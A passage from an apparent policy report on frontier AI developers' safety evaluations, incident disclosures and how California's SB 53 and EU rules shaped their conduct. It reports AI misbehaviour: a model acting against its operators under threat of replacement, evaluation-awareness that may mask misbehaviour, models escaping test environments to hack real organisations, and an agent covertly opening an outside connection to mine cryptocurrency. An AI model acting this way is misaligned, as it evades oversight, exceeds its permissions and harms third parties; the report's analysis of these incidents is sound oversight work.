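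xAI then began to publish cards regularly. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) followed on 26 August, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) on 19 September and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) on 17 November. The habit is therefore older than SB 53's duties, though not older than the European ones. It also didn't guarantee that xAI would act on the results. According to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, the release of Grok Code Fast 1 violated the framework xAI had published that same month.

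### The flagship models of 2026

This table condenses what FLI recorded about each company's flagship in its evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| | Meta (Muse Spark) | xAI (Grok 4.1) | Z.ai (GLM-5) | DeepSeek (V4), Alibaba Cloud (Qwen 3.5 Max), Mistral (Large 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High risk before safeguards | Benchmark scores, no risk tier | No details | Nothing |
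| Cyberattacks | Moderate risk or lower | Benchmark scores, no risk tier | One benchmark score | Nothing |
| Automated AI research | Moderate risk or lower | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Deception and misalignment | Moderate risk or lower | Two benchmarks, no risk tier | Nothing | Nothing |
| Outside testing before release | Eight firms | Not specified | None commissioned | No public mention |

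Without a risk tier, readers learn how a model scored on a test but not which score would have made the company delay the release.

FLI graded an outdated document for xAI here too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is from 7 April, two months before FLI stopped collecting evidence. The newer card would have filled one gap in the table, because xAI reports in it that outside evaluators tested an early version of the model. It would not have filled the others, because it has no tests of automated AI research and no risk tiers, only xAI's view that Grok 4.20 with safeguards does not pose “significantly more risk than prior generations”.

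Z.ai's one score was GLM-5's 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that asks a model to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Z.ai reported the result as an achievement and, according to FLI, did not connect it to any assessment of risk. Meta's Muse Spark got 43.5% on the same benchmark. The companies may have set the test up differently, but the models look about equally capable on it. Meta devoted about 15 pages of its report to whether Muse Spark's hacking ability was dangerous, while Z.ai published no such analysis and let anyone download GLM-5.

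Chinese law doesn't require dangerous-capability evaluations. FLI found no binding national rules that explicitly address frontier risks. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons as high-risk capabilities, but would require tests only for cyberattacks.

### Meta's hacking test

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, is more than 150 pages long. One of its main tests is Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the model must break into a system or crack a code to find hidden text.

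Meta ran Muse Spark in a simple program that let it alternate between reasoning and acting. The model could run commands and Python code on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many hacking tools, and could install more software. According to FLI, it could submit up to 100 flags per challenge, and Meta measured its success with one to 30 attempts. This is a serious effort to find out what the model can do, since a real attacker would also have tools and time.

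Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges on a single attempt. For comparison, Meta used the 93.0% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had run only 37 of the 40 challenges, but that can't explain the gap. If Claude had failed all three of the others, its score would have been:

93.0% × 37 ÷ 40 ≈ 86%

Meta also ran harder tests. CyScenarioBench has longer attack scenarios, and Muse Spark solved none of them. Meta concluded that the model was far from being able to automate the attacks described in Meta's framework. It rated the cyber risk moderate or lower and released the model in its Meta AI assistant.

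The comparison with Claude is the weaker part of this argument, because a model can trail its competitors and still be dangerous. The headline score also can't show whether Muse Spark set off the tripwire in Meta's framework, because that tripwire counts ten attempts at each simple challenge instead of one.

Within ten weeks, the same benchmark helped move Meta's next model into a higher risk category. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, gives a Cybench score of 92.9%, up sharply from the previous model's. Meta could no longer rule out that, without safeguards, the model was high-risk for cyberattacks. It added refusals and monitoring for hacking requests, judged the remaining risk moderate or lower, and released the model to outside developers as well. Meta published the change in category, having done nothing comparable for Llama 4.

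Muse Spark 1.1 still scored only 0.8% on ExploitGym and 0.5% on CyScenarioBench, the most realistic tests. But during one cyber evaluation it got onto the public internet and hacked a real organization, according to an August letter from US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) to Mark Zuckerberg. AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* attributes the internet access to a misconfigured test environment. Many real systems are easier to hack than a hard benchmark, so a score of 0.5% doesn't show that a model is harmless.

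### Weapons and loss of control at Meta

Most importantly, Meta admitted that Muse Spark without safeguards met Meta's threshold for high risk in chemistry and biology. Meta had tested scientific knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting and what it calls high-risk bottlenecks, the steps where an attacker would most likely get stuck. It ran the most sensitive tests on isolated computers without external tools, so the results probably understate the model's capabilities. Meta then added safeguards, and the released system refused or safely answered 98% of the BioTIER questions, well above the 80% that Meta's framework gives as an example requirement.

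The bottleneck tests also contain a worrying result about other companies' models. Meta compared Muse Spark with three open models, which it called A, B and C:

| Bottlenecks | Muse Spark | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Biological threats | 50.0% | 56.3% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| Operational execution | 92.0% | 92.0% | 62.0% | 33.0% |

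Model A did slightly better than Muse Spark on biological threats and equally well on execution. If Muse Spark is high-risk without safeguards, Model A probably is too, and safeguards on an open model are much easier to remove. Meta didn't name Model A, so it is unclear whether it comes from one of the lowest-rated developers.

Meta published unfavorable results on loss of control, including one from Agentic Misalignment, which tests whether a model under pressure, such as a plan to replace it, acts against the people it works for. Muse Spark misbehaved in 47.7% of cases, compared with 0% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. But on PropensityBench, Muse Spark was less inclined to choose harmful actions than leading models, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. Meta rated the overall risk moderate or lower, mainly because the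 model lacked the abilities to evade monitoring or speed up AI research beyond Meta's control.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognized tests as tests more often than any model it had examined before. This could undermine the other results, because a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test. Meta followed up and found that recognizing the test had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three measured dangerous capabilities.

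In Muse Spark 1.1, the rate on Agentic Misalignment fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. Meta may have fixed the problem, or the model may partly have become better at recognizing the test scenario, since its score on a test of situational awareness also rose from 29.3% to 55.1%.

Meta also tests variants separately, which revealed differences that tests of the standard model alone would have missed. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* shows that a version that reasons for longer was a little less safe on BioTIER than the standard model (95.4% against 98.0%) and less honest under pressure (82.5% against 89.1%).

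### xAI's virology test

xAI's most informative result in the Grok 4.20 card is from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment with viruses. xAI ran it on a single copy of the model, without safeguards. It didn't disclose whether Grok could use tools, how many attempts it had or how xAI prompted it, so a determined user might get more out of the model.

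Grok 4.20 answered 54% of the questions correctly, compared with 55% for Grok 4 and 22% for the human experts. In its first draft framework, xAI had suggested a maximum of 15%. xAI noted, fairly, that people who specialize in a question's exact topic would do better than the experts in the study.

xAI wrote that it had responded to its biology and chemistry tests with “initial mitigations”, which were filters that block requests for restricted knowledge. But it had already described “a new and more robust input filter model” for Grok 4.1 five months earlier, so the tests probably didn't lead xAI to add the filters, though they may have justified keeping them.

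In the Grok 4.20 model card, xAI wrote that the model did worse than humans on a test about genetic cloning, but the table on the previous page shows Grok at 67% and humans at 60%. xAI seems to have reused old text, since the sentence would have been true of Grok 4, which scored 45%. The error is small, but it understates a dangerous ability in the document that is supposed to report it.

The card reports a result for only one of the two numeric limits in xAI's framework at the time. The dishonesty rate was 27%, below the maximum of 50%. For the other limit, on restricted biology and chemistry questions, xAI wrote only that its filter refuses “almost all direct requests”. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether xAI had met the limit that matters more for catastrophic risk.

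### Grok 4.5 and 4.6

xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI, changed its model cards in July 2026. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) are much longer than the eight-page card for Grok 4.20, mostly because they describe what the models are good at. They also include more tests of biology and hacking, which the company generally ran without its production safeguards.

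The virology score rose to 65.5% for Grok 4.5 and 67.4% for Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI still placed Grok 4.6 “below the FAIF safety thresholds” for dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. FAIF is the company's framework, and xAI had removed every numeric threshold from the public version six weeks earlier. The Grok 4.6 card gives a verdict, which the Grok 4.1 card did not, but nobody outside the company can check it.

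xAI's reasoning about hacking also changed. In April, it argued that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase cyber risk because it did not exceed the best existing models on Cybench. In July, Grok 4.5 came first in xAI's own CyberGym chart with 80.4%. By the April argument this would have been a reason for concern. Instead, xAI wrote that the ability was most useful to defenders. The chart itself was misleading, because it put Claude Opus 4.8 at 0% on the grounds that Claude had refused the tasks. In August, xAI replaced that figure with Anthropic's own result without safeguards, 78.1%.

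Tests for some dangers covered by xAI's June framework disappeared from its model cards. The Grok 4.20 card included a simple manipulation game and an audit of how often the model sabotaged its operators, but the Grok 4.6 card has neither. Its closest substitutes are tests of honesty under pressure and of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

xAI did start to publish results on automated AI research, but as a selling point. It gave an early version of Grok 4.6 the task of speeding up its own chat service. In five hours, the model worked through 297 possible improvements and submitted seven, three of which xAI put into use. The gains were only 1.5% and 3.1% in two measures of speed. Meta measures the same kind of ability to find out whether AI development could outrun its safety tests. xAI didn't discuss that risk in the card.

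### How late the reports came

The table compares the release dates of Meta's and xAI's main models with the dates on their reports. Under SB 53, the report is due by the time of release.

| Model | Release | Report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Six weeks |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| *SB 53 takes effect* | *1 January 2026* | | |
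| Grok 4.20 | By 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Unclear |
| Muse Spark | Early April 2026 | 28 April 2026 | About three weeks |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Six days |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | None apparent |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | None linked in the announcement | Unclear |

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, noted at the time that it had no model card. If SB 53 covers xAI, as it probably does, xAI published the required information six days late, unless it had already put it somewhere else. The Grok 4.6 card has the same date as SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026). xAI corrected several results five days later and listed the corrections, which is good practice.

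Grok 4.7 is harder to judge. It uses a new, larger base model, so it should need its own report. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) calls it the strongest model the company had tested on refusals and reports that it let through 3.3% of risky hacking prompts. The announcement gives no scores for what the model can do without safeguards. It also doesn't link to a model card, though one may still exist. Grok 4.8 was still in training on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), so no report was due yet.

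Meta may have been late too. When it presented its new framework in early April, it already described tests of Muse Spark after deployment but only promised the full report, according to AllMind's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. A shorter document at launch could have satisfied the law in the meantime.

### Outside testers and their pay

Meta brought in far more outside organizations than the other five developers. According to FLI, Scale AI and HandshakeAI tried to get harmful answers out of Muse Spark, Irregular tested its hacking ability, and Apollo looked for deception. SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI and Frontier Design helped with biological risks. Meta gave outside testers a version without safety training, and they finished before Meta deployed the model widely in-house. The outside tests of GPT-5.5 ended after OpenAI had deployed it widely in-house.

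FLI could not establish whether Meta paid these firms or whether the firms may publish their findings independently. OpenAI offers payment to all its outside testers, though some decline it, and Google DeepMind also pays testers. Payment is not improper in itself, but a tester that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, so readers should know about any payment. SB 53 requires companies to disclose the extent of third-party involvement but does not require them to disclose who paid the third parties.

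xAI reveals less. It wrote that outside evaluators had received Grok 4.6 without restrictions and had confirmed its own findings on hacking, but it didn't name them or publish their results. It did name LatchBio, which tested how Grok 4.6 handles dangerous biology tasks, and SpaceXAI described the work as a complement to its internal tests. Z.ai told FLI that it had commissioned no outside tests of GLM-5 before release.

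None of the nine companies in FLI's index, including the top three, reported hiring anyone to check whether its dangerous-capability evaluations were accurate and well designed. Readers therefore have to take even Meta's detailed results on trust.

### Unpublished or never run?

The public record doesn't show whether DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral tested their flagship models thoroughly and withheld the results, or didn't test them at all. A company may have a good reason to withhold results, since a detailed report on biological weapons could help an attacker, or it may want to hide a bad result. Mistral might also have sent its results to the EU's AI Office, which doesn't publish them.

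How much silence reveals depends on how often a company publishes what it finds. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a company tested its model. If the company publishes only 20% of the tests it runs, the chance that it tested a model despite its silence is:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%

The silence barely changes the estimate. For a company that publishes 90% of its tests, the same calculation gives:

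(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

It would be alarming if Meta stopped publishing, but DeepSeek's silence shows little except that it prefers not to publish. Grok 4 shows how hard it is to infer testing from publication. In July 2025, xAI had published no results for the model but said it had run tests. It produced results six weeks later, but outsiders couldn't tell from the scores whether xAI had run all of the tests before the release.

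Outsiders can partly solve this problem by testing the models themselves, especially if the weights are public. In autumn 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the study. The DeepSeek models were worse at hacking than the best American model, which somewhat limits the harm.

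Meta tested three Chinese models on social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored 54.0%, Alibaba's Qwen3 47.2% and DeepSeek V3 41.2%, compared with 57.3% for Muse Spark. Meta chose open models because the closed ones refused too often. Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3 are older than the flagships FLI graded, so their successors may well be better at social engineering.

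Such tests show what a model can do, but they usually come after its release. If the results are bad, Meta or xAI can still add a filter or withdraw the model from its own service, but a developer that has released the weights can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

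## Did conduct change beyond the documents?

The six lowest-rated developers changed some of their conduct after August 2025, but little of the change clearly traces to the laws. In the best-documented case, xAI decided to limit sexualized images after a public scandal. Meta became more careful about how it releases its models. At the other four, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) recorded security and privacy incidents but little evidence of new safety practices.

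### The Grok images

Around the start of 2026, people on X discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. According to reports that FLI collected, Grok generated about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour during one 24-hour period. Researchers estimated that it made about 3 million sexualized images in less than two weeks, and that around 23,000 of them depicted children. Even over two full weeks, that would be more than one image of a child every minute:

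23,000 ÷ (14 × 24 × 60) ≈ 1.1

xAI's first response, on 4 January, was to blame the users. It warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 15 January it announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The Guardian found a day later that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. In March, three teenagers filed a class action alleging that Grok's image generator had turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material.

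Regulators had to use laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January and confirmed in February that he was investigating the company, according to The Criterion AI, a blog relaying a Reuters interview. SB 53 gave him no basis to act because the images fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

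The EU's Digital Omnibus has since specifically banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images without consent (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

SB 53 was never meant to cover such images, so the law did not fail here. But the episode came only days after xAI published its SB 53 framework. The company released an image tool without a safeguard that it could add within two weeks, and then added it to only one of the places where people used the tool. This is weak but worrying evidence about how carefully xAI would handle a more dangerous ability.

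### Safety staff and whistleblowers at xAI

FLI found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company had not answered the survey, which asks about safety teams, so it may have had safety staff that FLI didn't know about.

xAI has no public whistleblower policy either, though it described one in its survey response for the Winter 2025 index. FLI gave that policy 9 out of 10 for offering several ways to report misconduct, but 0 for anonymous two-way communication and 0 on every question about AI safety. For example, FLI found no protection for an employee who reports that xAI has broken its own safety framework.

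SB 53 should have changed this, since it requires an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, with monthly updates on the investigation. xAI answered before the law took effect, so it may have opened such a channel since.

xAI may have stopped updating the system prompts it publishes for Grok. It began publishing them in 2025, after two unauthorized changes to Grok's prompt, one of which led Grok to make racially charged statements, and it promised to keep them up to date. FLI recorded the last update as December 2025, although xAI released a new model the following spring. That date may be wrong, since FLI also missed xAI's newer framework. No law, including SB 53, required xAI to keep publishing the prompts.

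### Meta's releases and incidents

Meta let anyone download Llama 4 in April 2025. A year later it launched Muse Spark only in its own assistant, with safeguards to stop it helping with biological and chemical weapons. The restricted release is probably the most valuable change in conduct at any of the six companies, because Meta can still withdraw the model.

The laws don't obviously explain the move away from open release. None of them bans open release, and a company can charge more easily for a model that competitors can't copy. FLI's reviewers also noticed a change in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle.

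Despite Meta's caution, Muse Spark 1.1 hacked a real organization during a test. SB 53 probably did not require Meta to report the hack to the state, because it apparently injured nobody. Legislators narrowed the reporting duty late in the process. A California State Assembly analysis lists, among the changes to the bill, limiting some categories of incident “to those that actually result in harm”.

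This is a serious gap in the law. A model's escape from a test is a useful warning even if nobody is hurt, and regulators need to hear about it before a more capable model does the same. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and then send updates every four weeks. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still requires it to report serious incidents.

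### Meta's whistleblower policy and the Wynn-Williams case

As written, Meta's whistleblower policy is much better than xAI's. FLI gave it full marks for listing forbidden kinds of retaliation and for training employees. But FLI gave it 0 out of 10 on whether it states that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot stop someone from reporting a safety problem.

Meta has shown it is willing to enforce such agreements. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir called *Careless People*. Meta claimed she had broken the non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left, and in March 2025 obtained an emergency arbitration ruling against her. The ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. In June 2026 the Guardian reported that her lawyer considered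 himself barred from promoting the book too.

FLI's reviewers concluded that this case and others like it brought down Meta's governance grade. That seems fair, even though the memoir has little to do with dangerous AI models. An employee who learned that Meta had hidden a bad test result would consider how the company treats its critics as well as what the policy promises.

The case is little evidence of whether SB 53 works, because the ruling came before the law. But SB 53 would not have protected Wynn-Williams even if it had been in force, because it covers reports to the authorities and within the company, not books or conversations with journalists. It also does not protect contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, according to the same California State Assembly analysis.

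SB 53 may still have prompted the reporting procedures that Meta was developing in June 2026, which would send employees' reports to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. But the law had already been in effect for five months, so Meta was late in complying if the law covers it and its existing channels did not meet the requirement.

### Incidents at the other four

The most worrying incident at the other four companies was at Alibaba, where an agent called ROME began probing internal networks during training without being instructed to. It opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. According to FLI, a company firewall, not the research team, detected the unusual traffic. Alibaba then described the episode in a research paper.

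FLI's reviewers thought Alibaba handled the incident properly. The company probably disclosed a near miss that no Western law required it to disclose. Chinese rules on reporting incidents mostly concern illegal content.

DeepSeek handled a simpler problem less openly. In early 2025, the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database on the open internet. It contained more than a million records, including users' chats and keys for accessing other systems. DeepSeek had no security contact, so Wiz had to guess employees' LinkedIn profiles to warn the company. DeepSeek secured the database within about half an hour but never replied.

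In May 2026, nine months after the European duties began, hackers stole about 450 repositories of Mistral's source code and training data and threatened to leak them if nobody bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems and user data were unaffected. The company says it has a formal whistleblower policy with an anonymous channel, but FLI couldn't find the policy and scored it 0.5 out of 10.

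Mistral told Axios that FLI's approach penalizes open models. The company argued that its customers can build in the controls they need and that outsiders can examine the models. This is a reasonable defence against some complaints about transparency, but it doesn't help much with catastrophic misuse, because someone who can add safety controls to a downloaded model can also remove them.

Z.ai has a safety team with more than ten technical employees, but they work on immediate problems such as jailbreaks. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only one of the nine companies' leaders to sign FLI's statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Neither fact shows that a law changed the company's conduct.

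### The first alleged breach of SB 53

SB 53 can change conduct only if developers expect someone to enforce it. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes developers for failing to publish a required document, making a forbidden false statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking their own framework. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny for the largest companies. By contrast, the EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which would be about $6 billion for Meta, based on its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion.

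The first prominent accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that The Midas Project argued OpenAI's framework required additional safeguards for such a model, to prevent it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

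OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. In its view, the framework required the safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the model's safety report. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could rule out the model's ability to work independently for long periods, because an earlier, weaker model had led benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on proxies.

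The Midas Project is not neutral, and OpenAI had earlier subpoenaed it, but its argument relies on public documents. OpenAI's position also has a weakness, because an ambiguous promise does little to restrain a release if the company can decide what the promise means in the same report that announces the release.

Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project called the alleged violation especially embarrassing “given how low the floor SB 53 sets is”. The accusation was possible only because OpenAI had committed to specific safeguards at a specific risk level. A watchdog would struggle to make the same case against xAI, whose current framework defines no risk levels.

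### California sues OpenAI

Bonta moved against OpenAI later in the year, after a much more serious incident in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) adds that his office was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

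California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

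Johnson doesn't mention SB 53 in describing the complaint, so the lawsuit is poor evidence that the state is enforcing the new law, though it may still frighten other developers. If companies later contain their tests better, older law on nuisance and deception could therefore be part of the reason.

### Europe asks questions

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and the number of recipients as more than 30. If that number is right, the requests probably reached some of the lowest-rated developers. The requests covered safety, security and copyright.

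The Commission's public pressure has concentrated on the leading developers. On 11 September, when a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was “high time for these providers to get their house in order”. He said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

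The AI Office has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), or about one for each company that Mills says received a request. The office also depends on outsiders for information. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a complaints form for the public.

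It makes sense for regulators to look first at companies with the most capable models, especially after those models have hacked someone. But a careless company with less capable models can then expect little attention until it has a visible accident of its own.

### The leaders' retreat from pause pledges

FLI's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pause pledges, which are promises to stop developing or releasing a model that becomes too dangerous for its safeguards.

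OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic replaced several binding commitments with industry-wide recommendations that it does not promise to follow alone. It now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on its competitors. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Meta's default at critical risk was to stop development, and is now to continue under certain conditions.

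One reviewer blamed Anthropic in particular, writing that its retreat “has undermined safety frameworks across the board”. When the most safety-conscious company promises less, the others, including the lowest-rated, can promise less without looking worse by comparison.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic has kept its legal commitments separate from its voluntary ones since December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53. It described its Responsible Scaling Policy, in place since 2023, as its own view of best practice, which could go beyond the law.

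| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Meets SB 53 and other legal requirements | Sets out Anthropic's voluntary policy |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Covered | Covered |
| Cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Covered | Not covered |
| Automated AI research | Covered | Covered, with a different definition of the threshold |
| Penalty under SB 53 for breaking it | Yes | Probably not |

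The last row follows from the wording of SB 53, which penalizes a developer that breaks “its own frontier AI framework”. Anthropic has designated the compliance framework as that document, so it can probably weaken the voluntary policy without publishing the justification that the law requires for material changes. The law still prohibits it from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

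FLI notes that Anthropic's voluntary policy promises a public risk report every three to six months. If the report concerns a highly capable model and Anthropic withholds important information from the public version, at least one outside reviewer must examine it. SB 53 requires no such review. But the pause pledge was also in the voluntary policy, the document Anthropic can change more freely.

When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices. Two months later, it publicly weakened its pause pledge, which the law does not prevent.

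### Legal minimums or competition?

The laws may have encouraged the leaders to do less. Once a legal minimum exists, a company can point to its compliance and treat everything above the minimum as optional. SB 53 also penalizes companies for breaking their frameworks, which makes promises riskier. The timing fits this explanation for Anthropic and Meta, which both retreated within about three months of the law taking effect. Anthropic's separation of the two documents also fits it.

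Competition explains more of the evidence. OpenAI made its change in April 2025, before any of these duties applied and about five months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The new conditions at OpenAI and Anthropic also refer to competitors. In mid-2026, both companies endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to FLI, all three did so on the condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. A company mainly trying to do no more than the law requires would have little reason to set that condition.

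The laws also give companies no legal reason to remove a pause pledge from a voluntary document. Anthropic had already dealt with most of any liability concern in December by writing a separate compliance framework, so liability was probably not its main reason for later weakening the pledge.

So competition was probably the main cause, though the laws may have made the retreat easier to defend. The laws could have reduced the competitive pressure by requiring every covered developer to stop at the same level of danger, but none of them sets such a level. They mostly reward documentation. Meta's record fits that incentive well, because Meta promised to publish much more about its tests in the same framework in which it weakened its promise to stop.

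## Would the changes have happened without the laws?

Some of the changes clearly would have happened without the laws. Meta and xAI published their first safety frameworks before any of the laws applied. But xAI probably would not have written its December 2025 framework in that form without SB 53. Most of the remaining changes have several possible causes, and the ratings are too few and too noisy to separate those causes.

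Nobody can observe what xAI would have done in 2026 if Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 53. Measuring the law's effect requires estimating that unobserved outcome, which statisticians call the counterfactual, and comparing it with what xAI did. The estimate can be based on the company's own past or on similar companies that the law doesn't cover, but neither is a very good substitute here.

### The Seoul promise came first

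In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks by 10 February 2025, and four more joined later. Nobody could fine a company for breaking the promise, so the companies' record of keeping it is a rough guide to what publicity and a deadline can achieve without a law.

Voluntary commitments achieved quite a lot. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least twelve companies with safety frameworks, more than double the number at the start of 2025. Meta and xAI both published theirs by the commitments' deadline, about six months before the European duties began and almost eleven months before SB 53 took effect.

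Eight of the twenty signatories did not keep their central promise. In December 2025, METR listed six as having no framework at all: Mistral, Z.ai, 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other twelve kept the promise, some of them rather poorly. The Midas Project found vague and incomplete risk thresholds even at OpenAI and Microsoft. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights from theft, which matters more for catastrophic risk.

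The laws are therefore a poor explanation for the first frameworks. In the public record up to June 2026, none of the six lowest-rated developers published its first framework after the legal duties began. Any effect the laws had on public frameworks must be in later versions.

### Did later versions cluster at legal dates?

Meta and xAI published five new versions between the Seoul deadline and 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. Four of them came out within five weeks of the start of the European duties, SB 53 or European enforcement. The exception was Meta's second version, in April 2026.

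Five weeks on either side of those dates covers about a third of the days in the period. If the companies had picked their publication days at random, the chance of at least four versions out of five landing that close would be:

5 × (1/3)⁴ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁵ ≈ 4.5%

The apparent clustering depends on the five-week limit. xAI's latest version came out 33 days before European enforcement began, so a four-week limit would exclude it. That would leave three matches, and the chance of getting at least that many rises to about 12%. xAI's August 2025 version also has another possible cause, because the company was already three months late with an update it had promised.

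The wording of xAI's documents is better evidence of the laws' influence than their dates, because a company could publish near a legal date by coincidence but is unlikely to match a statute's definition by accident. xAI took its definition of catastrophic risk in December 2025 from SB 53, and its risk categories in June 2026 from the EU's Code of Practice.

Anthropic keeps one document for the law and another for its voluntary policy, so the timing of each can be compared with legal dates. METR's *Published company policies* dates eight versions of the voluntary policy, from September 2023 to May 2026. None came out in the month of a legal date or the month before. The compliance framework, by contrast, appeared on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's equivalent document fits this pattern less well. TensorFeed, an obscure website, dates it to May 2026, which would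 be more than four months after SB 53 took effect and more than two months before European enforcement.

### Companies can act before a law applies

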